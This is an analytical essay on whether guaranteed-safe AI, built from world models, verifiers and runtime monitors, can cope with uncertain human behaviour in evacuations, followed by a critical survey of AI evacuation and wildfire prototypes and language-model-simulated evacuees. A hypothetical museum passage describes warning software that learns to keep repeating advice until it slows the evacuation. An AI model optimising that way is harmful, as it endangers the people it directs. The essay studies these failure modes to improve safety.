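A designer who doesn't know whether crowds panic may assume that they do, expecting people to be safer than the model predicts if the assumption is wrong.

This is sound reasoning for some decisions. An architect who assumes that frightened people will halve the flow through a door will make the door wider, and a wider door does no harm if they stay calm. But the assumption is cautious only if the model overstates the probability of failure, or at least does not understate it, for every action under consideration:

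probability of failure under M, given a ≥ true probability of failure, given a

If this condition holds for every action, any action the verifier approves is at least as safe as the model predicts. In the invented hall, if the social model is true, the condition holds for action A, which the panic model wrongly predicts to be unsafe, but not for action B, which the verifier approves.

The panic model makes a pessimistic assumption about how frightened people behave at the doors and an optimistic one about how soon they get up after a vague message. Studies of real evacuations give little reason for the optimism, since people who are unsure what is happening often stay to find out. A designer who thinks of the model as "the worst case" could easily overlook the optimistic assumption, because it seems harmless to assume that calm people do as they are told.

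In a post about assurance for autonomous systems, the University of York asks whether a system's world model can represent the causal relationships that safety claims depend on. The panic model doesn't link the clarity of a message to how long people take to act on it. A and B differ mostly in clarity, so the model is unfit for comparing them, even if it might describe a jam well.

A properly cautious model would make pessimistic assumptions about both. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something like this when they say that a world model should, where feasible, "conservatively over-approximate" the effects that matter for safety. Nora Ammann, a co-author, explains the idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model might predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The prediction is imprecise, but if it is true, it is enough to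 prove that nothing will overheat.

For the hall, such a model could allow any flow down to the panic model's rate, and let each person start at any time up to that person's start time in the social model. If the flow doesn't depend on when people arrive, the worst case combines the latest starts with the slowest flow, because delaying someone or slowing a door can never make the last person leave sooner. In this worst case, A takes 570 seconds and B takes 690, so the verifier rejects both.

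In a simulation like the escape-panic model, the flow depends on when people arrive and how hard they push. An early start could be worse than a late one if it brought everyone to the doors together, so the verifier would have to search the combinations instead of assuming that the latest start was the worst.

### How rare panic would have to be

The designer could instead give each model a probability. Let p be the chance that the panic model is right about the crowd in the hall, and suppose the social model is right otherwise. Then A fails with probability p and B fails with probability 1 − p.

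On these figures, A is more likely than B to succeed whenever p is below one half. A also leaves fewer people inside on average, 144p compared with 127(1 − p) for B, as long as p is below about 47 per cent. Someone who concludes from the field studies that panic is rare therefore has good reason to choose A.

Certifying A is much harder. If the designers use the social model and promise that A will succeed 99 per cent of the time, their error d is exactly p, and the promise holds only if p is at most 0.01. Knowing that panic is rare is not enough to establish that limit. Researchers would need about 300 comparable emergencies without any panic to support it, and they have nothing close to that for trapped crowds.

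The same evidence can therefore justify choosing A without coming close to guaranteeing its safety. If a consultant certified B using a panic model, a regulator who insisted on a guarantee might choose B, even though it fails 99 times in 100 when p is 0.01. It would be better to approve A and state that its failure rate is uncertain.

The probability p also depends on what the system does. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that people's reactions to a robot change with the robot's path, and argues that world models should therefore represent what people are thinking. In the hall, a warning that names a clear way out might make panic less likely than one that only mentions a fire. A designer who estimated p from crowds that heard a bell, and applied it to every announcement, would be assuming that p depends only on the crowd.

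### An action that passes under both models

Action C is the same plain warning with half as much exit capacity again. Suppose the hall has two equal doors and staff open a third one like them. In the panic model, the flow rises from 1.2 to 1.8 people per second, and the last person leaves after

30 + 40 + 600/1.8 = 403 seconds

In the social model, the three doors can take 3.75 people per second, which is faster than people arrive, so nobody queues. The last person leaves at 280 seconds, 40 seconds after the last person starts moving. The table also includes the cautious model, which combines late starts with jammed doors.

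| Action | Panic model | Social model | Late starts and jammed doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain warning | 570 seconds, fails | 310 seconds, passes | 570 seconds, fails |
| B: delayed, vague message | 430 seconds, passes | 520 seconds, fails | 690 seconds, fails |
| C: plain warning and a third door | 403 seconds, passes | 280 seconds, passes | 403 seconds, passes |

C passes under both the panic and the social model, so it passes whatever p is. The designers can pay for a door instead of having to settle how often crowds panic, a question about psychology that they can't answer.

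The same reasoning applies to a set of models. If an action's failure probability is at most e under every model in the set, it is also at most e under any weighted mixture of them, since an average can't exceed its largest member. If the truth is not one of these mixtures, the true risk is at most e + d, where d is now the distance from the truth to the nearest mixture. Adding a plausible model to the set can shrink d, but fewer actions will then meet the limit of e under every model.

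C still relies on assumptions about people. In the panic model, each door lets through 0.6 people per second, so the two original doors can clear only 456 people between 70 and 450 seconds. The other 144, about a quarter of the crowd, must use the third door, or C fails in the panic model as well. But at Summerland, most people who were apart from their group left by the entrance they knew, and at the Station some exits went unused. A steward at the third door calling people over may be as important to the guarantee as the door itself.

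The jam could also be worse than the panic model predicts. If everyone starts at 30 seconds, C succeeds as long as at least 1.58 people get out per second, which is about 42 per cent of the normal flow through three doors. In the model, the flow is 48 per cent of normal, so a slightly more violent crowd, or one that blocked a doorway completely, would make it too low for C to succeed.

### Which models to include

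Someone must decide which crowd models an action has to be shown to be safe under. A short list may leave out the model that matches the real crowd, but if the list covers every crowd anyone can imagine, no action will pass.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging theories by the evidence. It describes a committee of wise people whose theories fit the available data equally well. One member has the true theory, but nobody knows who. Although that member could be outvoted, the committee can't underestimate the true risk if it acts on the highest probability of harm that any member predicts.

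Some theories are more plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues weight them. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and revises it as data come in. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all theories ranked above it. It allows an action only if every remaining theory predicts an acceptable risk.

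They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the list. While it is on the list, the highest risk predicted by any listed theory is at least as high as the true risk.

Suppose the designers of the hall's system want 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) even if the true theory had a prior probability of only 10 per cent. Then α must be below 0.005. If the panic and social models are the only two theories, the panic model stays on the list, and the verifier has to reject A, until the panic model's probability falls to about half a per cent.

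Collecting more data won't necessarily show which theory of crowds is right. One theory might match the social model in drills and small fires, but predict that people jam the doors only when the last exits are closing. Both theories predict the same behavior in drills, so their relative probability stays the same however many drills researchers run. Bengio and colleagues derive the same result for two theories that differ only on whether the system's record of harm is accurate. The data can't distinguish between them as long as the recording works.

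The verifier's own decisions can also prevent an error from being corrected. Yu notes that errors in a world model can persist through updates. If the verifier blocks plain warnings because its model predicts panic, nobody collects data on how the system's crowds respond to them, and the assumption that they cause panic is never tested.

The proof also requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. Very probably, no one has written down the exact truth about crowds. Bengio and colleagues show that, with enough independent data from one fixed source, the system will settle on the theories closest to the truth. But those theories may still be badly wrong about a trapped crowd.

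Bengio and colleagues tested such a filter on a simple game. In each round, a simulated player picks one of ten options and receives a reward. If the reward is above a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends, so the player has to seek rewards while avoiding any that are too large. A game lasts at most 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

When α was close to zero, the filter rejected almost everything, so few games exploded but the player earned little. With α close to one, the filter rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. Intermediate settings did about as well as averaging the risk over all the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. Bengio and colleagues list controlling excessive caution first among the remaining problems.

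When the filter rejected every option, the game ended. In a burning hall, rejecting every announcement leaves 600 people in their seats until they smell smoke. The verifier therefore has to assess silence as an action too. The filter works for a system that can safely do nothing, such as one that declines to answer a dangerous question, but an evacuation system cannot safely do nothing.

A designer could instead require that the system cause no more harm than doing nothing would. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, includes specifications of this kind. For the hall, this would avoid the deadlock, but it sets a low standard. Both A and B are probably better than silence, so both might pass, which would not help the designers choose between them.

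A limit on the risk of each action is also weaker than a limit on the risk over the whole emergency. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of harm, have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one harm. Even if a system had a 99 per cent guarantee for each of 25 announcements, and their risks were independent, at least one announcement would cause harm in 22 per cent of evacuations.

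### Whether anyone can model people well enough

The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework leaves the main problem unsolved. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says a world model and a verifier have only "moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why.

The invented hall supports his main point, since neither verification showed which crowd was in it. But writing down the panic model did reveal the assumption that people respond to a vague message within 30 seconds, which an official who was merely "playing safe" might never have stated. His alternative would probably lead to much the same assumptions as a cautious model, which needs to include late starts and jammed doors, because anyone who asked what could go wrong in the hall would think of both.

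An explicit assumption helps only if somebody questions it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that realistic simulations can lead operators to rely too much on a model's predictions, even when they are flawed, and that making the model easier to interpret won't solve this. A manager who watches a simulation of 600 people calmly leaving a hall may not think to check how long the model assumes they take to stand up.

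*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes another critic, Andrew Dickson, who objects that any guarantee will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. A commenter on his essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accuses him of attacking a straw man, because he described simulating entire human bodies to prove that a piece of DNA is safe when the proposal was to check much narrower questions. Guarantees about crowds can be defended in the same way, since a verifier needs a limit on how late people start to leave and another on how slowly the doors can clear, rather than a simulation of 600 minds.

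Even these two limits are hard to set. One reader of Ammann's reply asks how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology, and another rejects the idea that useful over-approximations are feasible. In the hall, limits that are certain to hold would be useless, because every action would fail under them. A crush can block a door completely, so the lowest possible flow is zero, and someone who is asleep or refuses to leave may never start moving. The designers can choose tighter limits that will probably hold, but they would again need data about people to know how probable that is.

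Ammann accepts part of this criticism. She thinks the approach suits domains that scientists understand well, but is less suited to problems that depend on individuals' actions in ways that the law of large numbers can't average out. Under this law, the average of many independent events is predictable even when each event isn't.

How well an average predicts a crowd's behaviour depends on how independently people act. Suppose each of 600 people in a hall has a 1 per cent chance of pushing, regardless of what the others do. About six will push, and the chance of more than 20 pushing is below one in 100,000. If instead there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone pushes at once, the average is still six, but one hall in 100 will have 600 people pushing, so the average is nearly useless as a guide. Real crowds are probably somewhere in between, because people in danger watch each other and sometimes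 run because others run.

Nor does the law help with the slowest person, on whom the required time depends. In the social model, everyone has started by 240 seconds after a plain warning. Real evacuations have no such cut-off, and 13 per cent of one group of World Trade Center survivors took more than about 17 minutes to start leaving. Under action C, anyone who starts after 410 seconds is still inside at the time limit. If each person independently has one chance in 1,000 of starting that late, the chance that at least one of them does is

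1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ = 0.45

To keep it below 1 per cent, the designers would need to reduce each person's chance to about one in 60,000. An announcement is unlikely to achieve that, but staff who check the toilets and the back rows might, so the model would have to include them.

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. It also calls for an explicit model of the "common ground" between a system and its user, which is what each can assume the other understands. Without common ground, people who hear a loudspeaker mention "an incident" may think it is something minor. The paper recommends building these parts from symbolic rules or ordinary software rather than neural networks, so that people can prove things about them. Rules are easier to check, but a proof about the rule "people leave when they understand the danger"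 doesn't show that people follow it. Someone whose child is in another room may understand the danger and go to find the child instead of leaving.

Guarantees may be more practical if they cover less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as an area for research, and notes that guarantees can apply to only some parts of a system. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest using rigorous models for the engineering and weaker ones for the social side. In the hall, engineers could prove that the loudspeakers will work and the third door will unlock, and present the crowd's response as a condition of the overall guarantee. The guarantee would be more modest, but a fire officer could see which part of it is backed by evidence.

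Ammann's programme has started with cybersecurity, where people's behaviour matters less. Ammann hopes to extend it to energy networks, transport routing and epidemic modelling, which depend heavily on what people do, but the plan's list of examples doesn't include evacuations. Under the plan, verifiers of scientific models with uncertain causes may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than whether it is correct. The panic model of the hall would easily pass that test. Ammann also expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that people will need to examine these with particular care.

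### Checking the crowd against the model

Ammann's other answer to the critics is to have a monitor compare what happens once the system is running with what the model predicted. If the two differ too much, the system switches to a more conservative plan. One of her readers objects that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. This seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. But since the guarantee depends on the model, the monitor and the backup plan have to be good enough to save people when the model fails.

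Whether they are depends on the action. Suppose the system chooses A, relying on the social model, and staff are ready to open the third door if the crowd jams the first two. In the 30 seconds after the first people reach the doors, the social model predicts that 75 will get out, and the panic model predicts 36. A counter at each door could detect the difference. If the doors are letting through only 1.2 people per second, and the third door raises this to 1.8, everyone still gets out in time provided that it opens no later than 210 seconds after the warning, because

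1.2 × (210 − 70) + 1.8 × (450 − 210) = 600

That leaves staff 110 seconds to act after the first half-minute of counting.

Suppose the system relies on the panic model and chooses B, planning to give the plain warning if people don't move. In the social model, the crowd needs 310 seconds after a plain warning to clear the hall, so that warning must come by 140 seconds. The vague message goes out at 120 seconds, and even in the panic model nobody stands up until 150. A monitor therefore couldn't tell that people were staying in their seats until it was too late for the plain warning to clear the hall in time.

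Ammann describes a way to build this difference into the verification. The verifier has to show only that the system can still switch to a reliable backup at every moment while the main plan is running, not that the plan will always succeed. In the hall, A meets this test until 210 seconds if opening the third door is a reliable backup, while B fails it before anyone moves.

But a count at the doors is not enough to choose the backup. A low count may mean that people have jammed the doorway and need another way out, or that they are still looking for their friends and need a clearer instruction to leave. Repeating the warning to a crowd already pressing on a blocked door could make the pressure worse, so the monitor would need to cover the seats as well as the doors.

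## AI systems that warn and direct people in emergencies

Researchers are training AI systems to direct crowds and to predict who will leave home when a wildfire approaches. Rescuers have used drones after disasters including the September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina and floods in Mexico in 2016. *Are we in this together?* (Kordoni, Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues, 2023) points out that research on rescue drones has mostly aimed to give emergency teams a better view of the scene. Software that tells the public where to go also has to predict how people will respond.

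### Routes learned by trial and error

Several recent prototypes use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and learns to choose those that earn a higher reward. *GPEvac* (2026) uses it to choose escape routes during a shooting. In one building layout, a typical trained version cut people's exposure to the shooter by 58 per cent compared with a simple "greedy" rule, but evacuation took 28 per cent longer. The best version also did better than a more careful set of hand-written rules.

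It did so partly by giving advice that people might find hard to follow. The software sometimes sent people who were two or three rooms from the shooter into the hallway to escape, when a cautious rule would have kept everyone hidden. A real teacher might refuse, or wait for a colleague to go first, and the class could then reach the hallway at a worse moment than the software had planned for. The simulation can't show how often that would happen.

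*Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Crowd Flow Control Using Dynamic Barriers* (2026) describes software that uses an image of a real crowd to build a simulation with people in the same places, and learns where to put barriers. Its layouts performed better than the existing one and also worked for crowd sizes it had not trained on. But the image shows only where people are standing, so the simulation relies on assumptions about how they will move after a barrier is shifted.

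In *An effective control of large systems of active particles* (2025), a robot learns to lead simulated people to an exit. After about 60,000 time steps of training, according to the paper, the robot has learned the fastest and most effective way to do it. That result can hold only for people who respond to a robot as the simulated people do.

Kordoni and colleagues cite experiments in which real people followed a robot's guidance in an emergency even after seeing it make a mistake. They were less likely to follow it if others were walking a different way. The first finding makes it more reasonable to assume that people will obey, but it also means that a crowd may not save itself by ignoring bad directions.

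None of these three prototypes appears to have a formal guarantee. Their developers report simulation results, which are evidence about the software only if the simulated people behave realistically.

### Predicting who will stay in a wildfire

Researchers have better data on wildfires, because they can survey households afterwards. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys from three American fires to test FLARE, a system that predicts whether a person will leave or stay. FLARE assumes that people decide based on how much danger they think they and their homes are in. A language model estimates these perceptions from a person's survey answers, then uses them and a record of similar cases it previously got wrong to predict the decision.

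The table compares FLARE, running on the language model Claude 3.5, to the language model GPT-4o without FLARE and to a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees.

| Method | Fires used | Correct predictions | Share of those who stayed that it identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | All three combined | 73.8% | 31% |
| FLARE | All three combined | 89.5% | 75% |
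| Random forest | Trained on Marshall, tested on Kincade | 80.0% | 0% |
| FLARE | Trained on Marshall, tested on Kincade | 76.5% | 87% |
| Random forest | Trained on Kincade, tested on Marshall | 54.0% | 0% |
| FLARE | Trained on Kincade, tested on Marshall | 87.0% | 92% |

Chen and colleagues say that FLARE was the most accurate method in both tests on a new fire, but in the Kincade test the random forest got more predictions right. It did this by predicting that everyone would leave, which is useless to an official deciding which households to visit. FLARE identified most of the people who stayed in that test, but only 43 per cent of those it expected to stay did. An official using it would miss few of the households that stayed, but more than half of the visits would be to people who were going to leave anyway.

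GPT-4o on its own predicted that most of the people who stayed would leave, which is the mistake a planner should worry about most. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that language models overestimate how rational people are. That may partly explain the mistake, though staying can be rational for someone outside the evacuation zone. These language models are also fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

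FLARE predicts whether people leave, but traffic planners also need to know when. *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (2026) reports that many households delay because they are making last-minute preparations, are unsure how close the fire is, or rely on unofficial information. It also notes that people who answer paid online surveys tend to be younger and better educated than the public, so predictions based on their answers may be inaccurate for other households.

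Some of the unofficial information is false. Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster* describes a study in which software trained on social media posts from Hurricane Harvey learned to spot false reports about compulsory evacuations and shelters. This could help curb "panic and confusion", according to the article. Confusion seems more likely than panic, since a family that believes a false report about a shelter may calmly drive to the wrong place.

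### A drone that listens for "we"

Kordoni and colleagues designed a drone that would use the shared identity account. When it finds an injured person with another survivor nearby, it either asks the survivor for help or calls a rescuer, depending on signs of shared identity in how the survivor talks.

To train the software, the researchers collected 200 remarks that survivors of attacks, fires and other emergencies recalled in 66 YouTube videos. Two people judged whether each remark expressed a shared identity. "We have to go" did, while "I am getting heck out of here!" did not. The researchers dropped the 19 remarks on which the judges disagreed. This made the task easier than it would be for a real drone, which can't skip ambiguous remarks.

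The researchers trained a language model called BERT on 63 remarks and tuned it on another 63. When it compared a "shared identity" remark from the second set with one of the other kind, it gave the "shared identity" remark the higher probability 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The 89 per cent figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers tested the model on the same remarks they had used to tune it.

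They then turned 54 further remarks into imaginary rescues. If the survivor agreed to help, the drone scored three evacuations, because the rescuer was free to save somebody else. The drone that listened to the remarks achieved 149 expected evacuations, compared with 145.4 for one that always called a rescuer and 138.8 for one that always asked the survivor to help. In a second test on artificial data, the listening drone again did best, by 1.3 to 2.9 evacuations out of a possible 99.

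Kordoni and colleagues call the gain modest and the result preliminary. They calculated it without flying a drone or asking anyone to help. The calculation assumed that survivors whose remarks expressed a shared identity would help, so it tested only whether software could recognise such remarks. Plain announcements such as "A bomb has gone off!" counted as showing no shared identity, but in the footage of the Leytonstone knife attack, passing on information was one of the most common ways people helped each other.

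The drone might also influence the answer. Helping may itself create a sense of unity, which the interviews with survivors could not rule out. If it does, a drone that asks everyone for help might find more willing helpers than one that first listens for the right words. The software also works only in English, and Kordoni and colleagues warn that this could give English speakers a better chance of survival.

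### Evacuees played by language models

Some researchers now use language models to simulate people in an evacuation. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) proposes using these simulated evacuees to test alarms, evacuation strategies and rescue robots. They would then be part of a world model, and it would be important that they behaved like real people rather than people in films. Scientific American's *There Goes Hurricane Florence; Here Come the Disaster Myths* notes that disaster films often show people running around in helpless panic, and language models have learned from plenty of text that describes such scenes.

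Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations*, simulated 600 office workers, 100 with each of six personalities. The workers received up to five increasingly serious fire warnings, and after each one a language model chose "Evacuate", "Continue" or "Panic" for the worker. About 100 workers panicked, including most of those with the "neurotic" personality. One of these explained, "My heart races, and I act irrationally." In this simulation, panicking meant standing still until rescued.

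This is close to the panic of popular belief, but the researchers had supplied most of it by listing panic as an option and telling the neurotic workers that they were anxious, impulsive and emotionally unstable. The workers with a neutral personality all evacuated. In a separate test, they always helped panicking colleagues, while workers whose description included "unaltruistic" and "uncooperative" always refused to help. Results this uniform suggest that 100 workers with the same personality behave more like one person asked 100 times than like 100 different people. Calzolari and colleagues leave comparison with real evacuations to future work.

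Other simulations also suggest that language models portray people as too orderly unless instructed otherwise. In *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations*, Wang, Lucas and colleagues (2025) simulated 80 people in a school with a gunman and compared their behaviour with what crisis-response experts expected. The experts expected 28 per cent to run with the crowd, 26 per cent to hide where they were, 10 per cent to fight, and 12 per cent each to run and then hide, run alone, or freeze. The simulated people nearly always hid if there was a hiding place nearby or ran if they could reach an exit.

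With four language models, the total variation distance from the experts' figures was between 0.46 and 0.49, so 37 to 39 of the 80 people would have had to behave differently to match the experts. The researchers then had another language model rewrite the characters' personalities until their behaviour fitted better. A mathematics teacher rewritten as "easily overwhelmed" still hid when he was supposed to freeze. After further rewriting made him more inclined to heroism, he fought. The rewriting reduced the distance to between 0.10 and 0.28, or 8 to 22 people.

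Part of the improvement carried over to a different building. In an office, characters tuned in the school had a distance of about 0.25, compared with 0.49 for untuned characters and 0.17 for characters tuned in the office.

However, the target was expert opinion, not a record of what people did. If the experts had expected half the school to stampede, that would have been the target. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' figures may miss rare responses. When they showed their simulation at a workshop, experts liked its varied behaviour but worried that too many characters froze.

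*An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate 704 pedestrians in groups of 11, each group in a plaza with a moving attacker. Of the 311 pedestrians who had thought everything was normal and then heard someone shout, 92 per cent felt more urgency, but only one pedestrian concluded that there was danger. Real crowds in British false alarms also tended to discount the first sign of trouble. But the researchers had described shouts to the model as uncertain evidence, and seeing the attacker directly as strong evidence of danger, so the simulated reactions partly follow the instructions.

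None of the simulated pedestrians resumed their ordinary activities after stopping them. At Leytonstone, passengers returned to the victim when the attacker left, and others began using the station almost as usual. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because the simulation ended after four minutes at most, with the attacker still present. But researchers could still use details like these to test language-model evacuees against footage of real emergencies.

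The same simulation illustrates the danger of out-of-date directions. Of the pedestrians who learned of a usable exit, 89.5 per cent escaped, compared with about 1 per cent of those who did not. This gap exaggerates the value of the information, because people who survive longer have more time to find an exit. But 58 pedestrians had heard only about a gate that had closed, and none of them escaped. A warning system that keeps recommending a blocked door could do similar harm.

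*Psychology-driven LLM Agents for Explainable Panic Prediction on Social Media* (2025) suggests that language models might show too little fear partly because developers' safeguards suppress negative emotions. Calzolari and colleagues think that training to follow instructions may explain why their neutral workers were so obedient. A designer who trusted such simulated evacuees would probably expect people to leave sooner than they really would, which is a dangerous error for a warning system even if the simulation is right about the absence of a stampede.

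### How messages change the people who hear them

A system that uses an accurate model of a crowd can make the model wrong by changing how people behave. Suppose staff in an office building always check a fire detector before making an announcement. The check takes two minutes, and people start to leave a minute after the announcement, three minutes after the detector goes off. New software skips the check and makes the announcement after 30 seconds. Based on the old data, people should start to leave after a minute and a half. But most of the announcements are now false alarms, and after a few months people wait three minutes after each one to see whether anyone else is going. They now start to leave three and a half minutes after the detector goes off, half a minute later than before the software was introduced.

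Too much trust in the software can also slow an evacuation. Suppose a museum has 600 visitors and two doors, each of which lets out one person per second. Without advice, 450 people head for the main entrance and 150 for the side door, so the evacuation takes 450 seconds. When the software announces that the side door is quieter, a third of those heading for the main entrance switch, and both queues clear in 300 seconds. The announcement works only because the other 300 people ignore it, but the software learns to repeat it. As visitors come to trust the software, more of them obey, until all 600 go to the side door and the evacuation takes 600 seconds.

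The content of a message can also change how people respond to the next one. Templeton and colleagues cite a study in which people saw emergency responders as more legitimate, and were more willing to be decontaminated, when the responders explained what was happening and why decontamination mattered. They also cite evidence that residents of tall buildings take guidance more seriously if they think it comes from someone acting in their interests. Yet of the 70 evacuation models that Templeton and colleagues reviewed, only 17 simulated any communication.

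Data on how people respond to one way of warning them are weak evidence of how they will respond to another. A designer should record the wording of each message and the false alarms that came before it, and re-estimate people's responses whenever the warning policy changes. Simulated evacuees run by language models could help to explore these effects, but only if they remembered earlier alarms and researchers had checked that they lost trust at a realistic rate.

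### What checking would require

The most useful data would be which exits people chose and when they started to leave, including the slowest people. Records should also describe the doors, including whether they were open. Lygizou and colleagues cite research showing that people's preference for a familiar exit can weaken when another door is open and they can see outside. A model fitted to data from a building with its fire doors closed could therefore be wrong about the same building with those doors held open.

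Researchers should test models on whole events left out of the training data, as Chen and colleagues did with the two fires. If they split the people from one fire at random, the test would include neighbours of people in the training data, who saw the same smoke and heard the same order. Researchers should also measure the errors that matter, such as failing to predict that someone will stay behind. A model that is right about 99 people in 100 may still make that error in every evacuation.

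Once the system is running, a monitor should measure how soon people move after a message and how many follow its directions, because the assumptions about these are the most likely to change. In the museum, counts at the two doors would show that the side door was filling up while there was still time to redirect people. The designers should decide beforehand how large a difference between the measurements and the assumptions triggers a change of plan, because an operator under pressure may be tempted to explain the difference away.

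If the model fails, trained staff should be able to take over. They need authority to overrule the software, a way to speak to the crowd that does not depend on it, and regular practice without it. People can also give wrong directions, as they did when they told workers in the south tower of the World Trade Center to return to their offices. But staff at the scene can notice and deal with things the model left out, such as a child looking for her parents.

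### Cost, privacy and scarce data

Simulations are cheap to run. For Wang and colleagues, the most expensive language model cost about 60 cents per round of tuning, and a full set of 15 rounds cost less than $10. At 60 cents each, 3,000 simulated emergencies would cost about $1,800. If none of them included a panic, that would show only that panic was rare among the simulated people. Drills, sensors and trained staff cost far more, but they provide evidence and protection that a simulation can't. A small venue that can't afford them would probably do better with clear announcements and a few well-drilled stewards than with software nobody has checked.

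Privacy is a stronger objection to some systems than to others. A monitor can count people at doors and in seats without identifying anyone and delete the pictures immediately, but the drone has to listen to frightened people's conversations to work. Its small advantage in the simulated rescues seems a weak reason to accept that, especially before anyone has shown that it can predict who will help.

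The strongest objection is that there is too little data. False alarms can fill part of the gap, because people often believe the danger is real and cameras may record when they start moving and which door they choose. Building managers could share this footage with researchers, with faces blurred. But false alarms seldom involve smoke or a closing exit, so the footage would help more with predicting when people will be slow to leave than with predicting what a trapped crowd will do.
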